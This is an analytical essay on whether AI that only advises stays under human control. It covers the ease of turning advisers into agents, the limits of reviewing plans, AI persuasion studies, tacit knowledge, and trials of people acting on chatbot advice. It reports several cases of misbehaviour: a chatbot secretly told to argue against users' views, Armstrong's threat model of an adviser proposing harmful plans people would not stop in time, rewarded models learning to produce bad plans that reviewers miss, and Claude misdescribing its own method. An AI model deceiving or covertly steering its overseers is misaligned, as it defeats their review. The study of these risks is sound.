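Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, seems to have used up most of this slack. By August 2026 its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. That figure is a share of delays, not of all working time, so it can't go straight into the formula. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject because it sells the agents. Still, a manager who sees such figures will look for approvals to drop.

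### From printing a plan to running it

Dropping them takes very little programming. A language model outputs text whether it is working as an adviser or as an agent. An adviser's text goes to a screen. To make an agent, a programmer writes a short loop around the model:

1. Send the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Find the next action in its reply, such as a command to run or an email to send.
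3. Carry out the action and add the result to the record.
4. Return to step 1, unless the reply was that the work is finished.

In step 3, the loop takes over the role of the adviser's user, as in Tallinn's "master" program. Writing the loop takes an afternoon, because nearly all the difficulty lies in the model. A user who pastes each suggested command into a computer without reading it is already doing the loop's job by hand.

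Often nobody decides to build an agent. A system administrator might write a script that reports which servers are short of disk space, then extend it to suggest which files to delete. After a month of good suggestions, she lets it delete those files overnight. One commenter on Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) calls the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression" in automation.

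Armstrong argues there that the adviser might recommend being turned into an agent. Suppose an owner asks for the best plan that uses the money, staff and equipment she has. The most capable thing she owns is the AI, so for almost any goal the best plan will be to let the AI pursue it. A commenter objected that Google Maps, if asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that telling a system to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He acknowledged that he had shown this only for a toy example, and that the real question was how far it generalised.

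The argument may generalise quite well, because it holds even if the AI has no wish to be free. An honest and accurate adviser to the insurer in the table would point out that the clerk accounts for nearly all the remaining time. The owner would then hear from her adviser what she already hears from her competitors.

An adviser that has been turned into an agent may not be a good one. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100), so it must be able to notice and fix its errors. Developers now train the leading models to do this, and for those models the step from adviser to agent is small. It could be larger for a system like LawZero's predictor, which learns only from a fixed set of records.

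### Plans that nobody can check

Some answers are easy to check even if they were hard to find. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to a Rubik's cube by making the moves, although by Yudkowsky's account it took researchers some thirty years to establish that 20 moves are always enough. Similarly, a simple program can check each line of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. The user then only has to confirm that the theorem is the one she wanted. In these cases it hardly matters where the answer came from, so an adviser that nobody trusts could still be very useful.

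Gwern credits Bostrom with this point about easy checks, and with the suggestion that people could verify a random sample of answers when checking all of them would take too much work. Sampling suits an adviser that gives thousands of similar small answers, such as which X-rays show a fracture, but it is much less useful for checking a single plan to reorganise a country's electricity supply.

People find out whether a plan works by carrying it out. In Yudkowsky's example, the adviser offers a DNA sequence and says it produces a protein that cures cancer. A biologist can't tell from the sequence how the protein will fold. She can make some and check its shape, but finding out whether it cures patients without harming them takes years of trials. An explanation may not help her much either. A chess computer's full explanation for a pawn move, for example, is a search through an enormous number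 of possible continuations.

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong observes that an efficient plan for curing disease would be a long list of programs to run, laboratories to fund and emails to send to politicians. The people deciding whether to follow it would therefore usually judge the AI's summary of where the list leads, and a badly designed system could describe killing everybody as curing everybody. Comparing sample summaries wouldn't help them choose a better way of summarising, because they wouldn't know what each summary was describing. Armstrong thought spot checks were the best available safeguard, but a weak one.

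Armstrong also argued that a search for plans that work will tend to find plans that people don't resist. Suppose the plan is to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then everybody else. An agent could start at once. People following a tool's advice would become suspicious after one or two deaths and stop. The plan would therefore fail, and a tool that searched for successful plans would not propose it. The harmful plans it might still propose are those that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. Armstrong concluded that a tool AI is only slightly safer than an agent.

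This conclusion seems too strong. It assumes that the system scores its plans by whether people will carry them out, and Karnofsky's tool and LawZero's predictor are both attempts to avoid that. But developers who reward a model when users like its advice bring back some of the problem, even unintentionally. If half of all bad plans look bad, a reviewer can catch that half. Once the model is rewarded for plans that look good, it stops producing the bad plans she could catch, and the bad plans that remain are the ones she would miss.

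Reviewers may also get worse with practice. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation and gradually lose the ability to notice a wrong turn. Gwern also describes pressure of work turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps. Approval from a reviewer who can't judge a plan and has no time to try may be worse than no review, if everyone further down the line assumes that somebody has checked the plan.

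### Advice as a way of acting

*Thinking inside the box*, a paper by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". But answering questions can have large effects on the world. Navigation apps, for example, only display routes, but Gwern notes that they change traffic and can make it worse.

Suppose 4,000 drivers commute between two towns by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 65 minutes in all. Then an app finds a back lane that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, less than a wide road's 45, so the app correctly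 tells every driver to use both narrow roads. With all 4,000 drivers on them, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before, even though each driver received the best advice for herself. Traffic engineers call this Braess's paradox.

An adviser could also influence people by persuading them, and two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how well AI does this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on text conversations that 6,923 people had with AI systems or human persuaders. Compared with people who had chatted about something unpolitical, elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.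 Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage came from the quantity of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and people were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. A person reading a long and confident plan is in much the same position. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers questioned again after about ten months, but someone who has to approve a plan often does so on the same day.

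Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found much smaller effects in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. A single conversation openly about basic income moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

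The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Only 60% of its users ever saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. This only partly explains its small effect, because passing remarks are evidently also much less persuasive than an argument. If the other 40% didn't change their minds at all, those who saw a mention moved by about 0.034/0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

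The studies are compatible because AI persuades people well once they are discussing the subject with it, but poorly when it has to wait for the subject to come up. People who ask an adviser for a plan have brought the subject up themselves. The closest comparison is a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the eight-week study. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, and told some of the chatbots to favour social media. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the effect in the eight-week study, and most of the change remained three weeks later. Changing a mild opinion about social media is still much easier than getting a minister to sign something.

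An adviser's usefulness and danger both depend on how often people do what it recommends. If they ignore it, as many hospital staff ignored what they knew about hand hygiene, it solves few problems and can't do much harm. If they nearly always comply, it makes little difference that a human carries out the action. Keeping people between the adviser and the action is worthwhile to the extent that they follow good advice more readily than bad advice. It is discouraging that participants in the first study failed to notice false claims, though they were talking about politics for 15 minutes and had nothing of their own at stake.

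### How far people have handed over the work

The June 2026 report of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) compares how people use Claude in ordinary chat (grouped with Cowork, an assistant for office tasks) and in Claude Code, which can work for hours by itself. A classifier rated, from 1 to 5, how much people left to the AI's judgement in each conversation. People left more to Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and its average rating across all conversations was 0.37 points higher. Someone writing a blog post in chat typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

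Differences in the tasks explain only about a third of the gap, and some of it remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. This supports the view that the step from adviser to agent is small, since much the same model does more by itself when the software around it allows that. But people who choose Claude Code may already have wanted to delegate. In another report, Anthropic looked at projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and found that the share with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

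AI companies have gone further with their own work, though to different degrees. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. That is less surprising given Amdahl's law. If writing code took a fifth of a research project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.25 times faster. By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was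 describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

Medicine has moved more cautiously. In a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, so the AI is in effect an adviser. For the next 400, a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

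This process turns an adviser into an agent openly and on a schedule. The first stage can catch an AI that is often wrong, but it can't establish that mistakes are rare. A system that got 3% of prescriptions wrong would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all of the first 100 right (0.97^100 = 0.048). That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but a regulator who used the same stages for heart drugs would be taking a much larger one.

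Elsewhere people have kept a large part in the work. Anthropic found that in chat and Cowork, users took about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of highly paid occupations as in those about the tasks of poorly paid ones. The company's economist Peter McCrory says that Claude does not yet handle all the tasks of any occupation on the US Labor Department's list, and that complex work still needs people to direct systems and catch errors (Fortune, July 2026). But firms may change those people's roles. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A company that has done so would find it expensive to go back to an AI that only advises.

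### What could keep people in the process

Gwern grants that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Regulators sometimes resist such pressure. They still require two pilots on large passenger jets, even though autopilots can fly most of the route and airlines would save money with smaller crews. Gwern doubts that the pilots make flying safer, because human error now causes most accidents, but accident figures don't include the accidents that pilots prevented.

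Professional licensing can keep an AI adviser from becoming an agent where the law already reserves an act for certain people. Nolla Health needed Utah's approval because an AI can't ordinarily prescribe. Anyone may write software without a licence, and people have delegated more to AI in software than in any other field. The lack of licensing can't be the whole reason, since programmers can also test code easily and undo most mistakes. Still, the contrast suggests that legislators can reserve a certain kind of decision for people for as long as they want to. The Utah pilot shows how they might stop wanting to. It also shows that they can control how quickly the rules change, and a state that loosens its rules in stages can tighten them again.

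Liability is a less dependable safeguard. A hospital that has to pay for every mistake its AI makes has reason to employ a careful reviewer. If the law instead holds whoever signed off liable, the hospital has reason to employ someone to sign, but none to give her time to read. To prevent this, the law would have to hold firms responsible for the quality of the review. Liability rules also stop at national borders, and an army or trading firm that expects a rival to use agents will press for an exemption.

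The best reply to the safety argument is that people carrying out a plan can protect others even if they can't judge the plan as a whole. Carrying out a plan by hand takes time, during which its effects become visible. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour. Clerks placing the same orders by telephone would have lost the money more slowly, and somebody would probably have questioned the orders. Slow human steps limit how much the whole process can be sped up, as Amdahl's law describes, but they also give people time to intervene.

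People can also refuse. Suppose a harmful plan needs the cooperation of 70 people, and each has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong with her own part and declining to do it. The chance that nobody declines is 0.95^70, or about 3%. The same arithmetic that hurt Oakland's jobs programme, with its 70 agreements, would help protect against a coup. As before, though, the calculation assumes independence, and the refusals may not be independent. One persuasive summary could mislead all 70 people, and an organiser might replace the few who refuse. But Armstrong himself relies on refusals when he says that a tool could not even propose to kill Abdul and then Beatrice. That rules out many plans that an agent could simply begin.

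Finally, a person who acts can be held accountable for it. A doctor who signs a prescription can lose her licence, and an investigator can ask her what she knew. Fear of being asked may make her refuse a plan she doesn't understand, so her ignorance can be useful.

How much of this protection survives depends on how a firm arranges the work. Seventy people who each carry out one part, and who can refuse without losing their jobs, provide a good deal of it, while one employee who approves 200 actions an hour provides hardly any. But employing one person costs much less, and the firm can still say that a human approved everything.

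## How much of a skill can be passed on in words

People can carry out an adviser's plan only if they can do the work. If the plan says to hang a crystal from a greased thread, somebody has to know how much grease to use. The argument for AI that only advises assumes that experts can pass on this kind of knowledge. Studies suggest that scientists often fail to pass it on in writing, but it is less clear whether they were unable to write it down or just didn't.

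### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell", and he explained this in terms of attention. A carpenter driving in a nail watches the nail. He relies on the feeling of the hammer in his palm to guide the next blow, but he doesn't attend to that feeling. Polanyi called the carpenter's awareness of the nail focal and his awareness of the hammer subsidiary. Switching attention to the hammer spoils the stroke, so an expert who tries to observe his own skill interferes with it.

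Some of what people rely on never reaches awareness. In an experiment that Polanyi describes, psychologists showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People came to expect the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned.

People can sometimes recognise what they can't describe. British police once had a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, but recognised Gold in a film of him walking about. An adviser that can send video can therefore convey things that one limited to text or photographs can't.

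Polanyi also held that all knowledge is ultimately tacit, because somebody has to understand the words. That may be true, but it doesn't distinguish skills that are easy to teach from those that aren't. A pupil needs tacit knowledge to read a page on long multiplication, but nearly every pupil has it.

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is", in a passage quoted by Kiesling (2010), in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*. Collins divides it into three kinds:

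- Relational tacit knowledge is what nobody has passed on for some ordinary reason. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the rules of its language.

Most activities mix different kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins points out that a cyclist needs somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to get through traffic, where she has to sense what drivers expect her to do.

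In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit. He says the human body prevents a cyclist from balancing by following written rules, and illustrates this with cycling on the Moon. The time a bicycle takes to topple is inversely proportional to the square root of gravity, so on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, it would take about 2.4 times as long. If gravity were weak enough, a rider could read a steering instruction and follow it before falling. Collins sees no way to make collective tacit knowledge explicit, although he allows that some genius may find one.

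### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which physicists called the TEA laser. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure, because the electric current that energises the gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. Anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could easily build another in a few days.

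For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in 1971, and later at the North American laboratories the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Successful laboratories had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Two scientists described failing to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. An AI that has read every paper on a subject but has never seen the apparatus is in much the same position.

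Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visitors got honest answers to their questions, but hosts did not always volunteer information the visitors hadn't thought to ask for.

Often the hosts didn't know what mattered either. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian physicist noticed this only because of his earlier experience. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very exact, but found it impossible to machine. A second British laboratory had filed the shape roughly by hand, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly well. Collins estimates that communication between the laboratories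 would have saved about six months and £2,000.

Some of what the laser builders knew could easily have been written down, such as that the electrodes needn't be exact and that banister rail will do. Collins later said that a lot of their tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that it could have been put into words but wasn't. His study is therefore good evidence that the papers of the time left out things a builder needed, but much weaker evidence that no paper could have included them. One later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first telephoned the article's authors to check the measurements.

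### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

A bell that rings for a long time has a high quality factor, or Q. If something vibrates f times a second, its vibration shrinks to half its original size in roughly

0.22 × Q / f seconds

Physicists at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a Q of 400 million means the ringing takes about 37 minutes to fall by half. This made sapphire attractive for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. But Collins (2001) recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that for about 20 years nobody in the West measured a Q of more than about 50 million, which corresponds to less than five minutes.

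To measure Q, a physicist hangs a sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to track how quickly the ringing fades. If energy leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, the measured Q is too low.

In 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting above about 20 million. He then looked in his notebooks and found this piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists still trusted him, because they had watched him work. In June 1999 he returned with another piece, and after a further week they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow group later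 repeated the result at Stanford with no Russians present.

Much of what they had learned is easy to state. Checkhov hung the crystal from a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate at the crystal's frequency and drain its energy. In trial runs he pumped out the air for only half as long as they did, so he could make more attempts. He kept making tiny adjustments for days, when they would have accepted a disappointing figure after a morning. A book by the Russians included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins remarks that a reader could easily have taken it as schematic.

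The grease was harder to describe. The same book said that a film of fat between the thread and the crystal was important, and suggested pork fat. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough". Checkhov sometimes ran the thread over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear instead. When the Glasgow group copied him, they found that only some people's skin worked, and their notebooks recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

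A lack of skill only partly explains the delay. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results or suspected that the Russians had special crystals, so they had less reason to persevere. A visit wasn't strictly necessary either, since an Australian group briefly reported repeating the measurement independently in July 1999. Collins suggests that papers should record how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes now, since somebody who knows that the first success took 17 months is less likely to give up after three weeks.

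Organisations can also lose skills that they once had. American nuclear weapons makers stopped producing a classified material known as Fogbank, and when the government wanted more years later, the records were incomplete and most of the experienced staff had left. Rediscovering the process took years, partly because the original makers had apparently not understood everything that made it work. Better records would have helped, but the makers would not have known to write down details they didn't realise were important.

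### When writing it down doesn't pay

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) think people too readily assume that unwritten knowledge can't be written, according to Kimble in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. Whether someone writes it down depends on the costs and benefits.

Suppose a physicist would need 100 hours to write and test a full guide to hanging crystals, and the guide would save each new group 40 hours. If only one other laboratory in the world is interested, a visit would take less time than writing the guide. If three groups will use it, the guide is worth writing because it saves 120 hours in total. Even then, the physicist may not write it, because she would do the work and the time saved would go to her rivals.

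The economists add that observers can mistake knowledge learned from a manual for tacit knowledge. Researchers who know their textbook so well that they never open it will appear to be working from unwritten knowledge.

This explains much of what happened with the laser and the sapphire, and it is encouraging for advisory-only AI. A system that interviewed Checkhov, watched him through a camera and drafted the guide could make a guide worth writing even for one reader. It could also answer that reader's questions without the telephone call that the American laboratory had needed.

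Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, object that Cowan, David and Foray fail to separate knowledge about the world from skills. They also think a body of knowledge can rarely be put entirely into writing without losing something. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, which at first recorded how it thought people should do the work and missed what they actually did, some of which turned out to be vital. He also reports Paul Duguid's worry that a message needs a codebook to interpret it, that codebook needs another, and so on, much as in Ryle's regress. In practice the regress stops when the reader already knows the trade. The Glasgow physicists could use Checkhov's tips because they already knew how to run a vacuum chamber.

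Cowan and colleagues are probably right about most of the details that Collins found missing from the papers. But they call knowledge that people cannot put into words "not very interesting" and set it aside. How much of a skill consists of such knowledge matters a great deal to anyone who has to learn the skill from an adviser.

### Knowledge of a particular time and place

Some knowledge is easy to state but hard to collect in time to use. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends heavily on what people know about their immediate circumstances. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could tell a planning office about a ship in one sentence, but by the time the office had gathered thousands of such reports and worked out a plan, the ship would have left.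 Hayek therefore wanted to leave the decision to the person on the spot, who could learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, collects cases of officials who ignored local knowledge. In one, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil fertile. Scott also retells a story in which Squanto, a Native American, advised English settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. This is better advice than a date in an almanac because the leaves come out late in a cold spring.

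Local knowledge can be easy to write down, as Squanto's one-line rule is, and the difficulty is often that the adviser doesn't have it. A farmer who asks an AI when to plant has to mention the frost in the lower field, but she may not think of it, just as the laser builders didn't think of their transformer. An AI agent would need the same information. It could collect some of it with its own cameras and sensors, but an adviser could also get those readings if someone gave it access.

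### Skill that passes through a machine

An AI can also pass on habits that nobody has stated. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so it could pick up how those workers questioned or calmed customers without anyone writing rules for it.

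Workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, presumably because they had little to learn from a system that imitates people like them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which a single worker seldom meets but which appear often enough in the system's training data.

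When the software broke down, workers who had been using it still did better than before they had it, so they seem to have learned something rather than simply copied out its suggestions. The economists were cautious about what the workers had learned. They called their evidence that the assistant spread tacit knowledge "suggestive" in the abstract of an earlier draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023) reproduces.

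Customer support is also an easy case for an adviser that outputs text, because the worker has to produce text. The assistant could write a complete reply and leave the novice to decide whether to send it. It could not do the same for a physical task, such as mounting a crystal on a greased thread.

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn something no human knew. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for concepts that were rare in human games, and kept those that a second network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried some new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. With only four players, it is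 hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ordinary practice. The concepts had no names, and the grandmasters had to work them out from the moves, which most players could not have done.

An AI that can talk may still not explain the method it actually used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the total was around 92. Another part worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

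Like Polanyi's cyclist, who rides well but has a wrong idea of how he does it, Claude did the task well but explained its method wrongly. Its explanation was still good for a pupil, because the school method it described works. The danger is greater when no textbook method exists. A model that had found a new way to judge which crystals will ring longest might give an explanation that sounds like a textbook but leaves out whatever made its judgements good.

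An AI model can acquire much of another's ability without any stated rule or explanation. Developers often train one model on another's answers, adjusting its internal settings until it answers similarly. People also learn from examples, but they can't study millions of them, and nobody can adjust the connections in their brains directly.

### What an adviser can and can't convey

Words can convey nearly all relational tacit knowledge once somebody has noticed that it matters. An AI's main difficulty is finding this knowledge, since much of it is missing from the documents the AI learned from. Video helps because a camera records things the expert never thought to mention. A film of Checkhov at work would have shown the length of his thread, though a viewer might still have assumed it was unimportant. An adviser that could compare films of successful and failed attempts might notice the difference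 without knowing what to look for.

Somatic tacit knowledge does not pass to people in words, pictures or video. Polanyi describes a blindfolded person learning to find his way with a stick. At first he feels the stick jerk against his hand, and later he feels objects at its tip. Describing the later experience to him doesn't produce it. An adviser can still suggest exercises, watch the learner through a camera and point out mistakes, which may shorten the practice considerably. Researchers have tried something similar with novices in a laboratory.

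Collective tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to classify. Collins denies that machines have knowledge, because they don't share people's social life. But language models learned to write acceptable English from text, without living among English speakers. Large amounts of text therefore seem to carry more of a community's knowledge than his account suggests, even if nobody can write out the rules. Some of that knowledge also reaches the people who use these systems. The support workers' English became more fluent with the assistant, particularly among those based abroad.

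Text is less useful for conveying standards that are local or changing. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but he thinks they can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. An adviser could report what customers in a town accepted last year, but a new baker would learn what they accept now from their complaints.

People can sometimes buy a product instead of learning the skill needed to make it. Two Canadian firms were soon making TEA lasers for sale, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. An AI that only advises could help design such products, but somebody would still have to get the first one to work.

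## What happens when people act on an AI's advice

The argument for AI that only advises also assumes that users receive an AI's answer intact. Since 2023, researchers have tested this in randomised trials with members of the public, doctors, small-business owners and laboratory novices. The most informative trials compare people without the AI, people with it, and the AI alone. People with the AI would do at least as well as the AI alone if they received its answers intact and acted on them, but they usually do worse.

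### Two thirds of the answers go missing

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK to play patients. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a student whose severe headache starts suddenly at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Some consulted one of three large language models (LLMs): GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or what they already knew.

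When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. If a third of the people using the models succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

Part of the loss happened before the models gave a useful answer. The share of conversations in which they mentioned a relevant condition ranged from only 65.7% with GPT-4o to 73.2% with Command R+. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

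Users then left about half of the remaining answers out of their decisions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random, so users could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

The models made this harder by being inconsistent. One told a user to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Bean said that very small differences in wording make very big differences in the advice. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark, quiet room and the other to go to an emergency room, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently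 wrong, study shows* (2026).

Users also made mistakes. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's answers. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information to test the model's suggestions against it later.

The gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller for the decision that matters most to a patient, which is whether to seek help and how urgently. It was smaller because the models alone were less accurate on this decision, choosing the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

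The participants were also not ill. They earned £2.25 and knew only what was in the scenario, whereas a real patient can say whether it hurts to bend their neck. The 94.9% comes from an easier task than advising someone, because the doctors who wrote the scenarios had already chosen the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and such a prepared case the "preformulation gap". A human doctor who received the same brief messages would presumably have missed things too, but no group in the trial consulted one, so we can't tell how much of the loss is specific to AI.

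Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with an AI that played the patient and consulted the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their results on a given scenario were unrelated to people's results on it. A company that tests its AI medical adviser only on simulated patients could therefore miss failures that real users will run into.

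### Doctors who ignore good suggestions

Access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one trial, even though doctors know which symptoms to report and can judge a suggested diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

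That comparison favours the AI somewhat. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors had to write their own, and 14 of the 50 had used such a system at most once before. Everett and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes a trial meant to fix this, in which doctors used a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them on a diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% and 82% under two ways of working with it, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

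*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a newer model, GPT-5, with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group first gave the three diagnoses they thought most likely for a complex case, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could change their answers. The table compares the three trials. The last column shows the doctors' gain from using the AI divided by the AI's lead over unassisted doctors. For the first trial, this is 2/18, or 11%.

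| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General cases, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| General cases, GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

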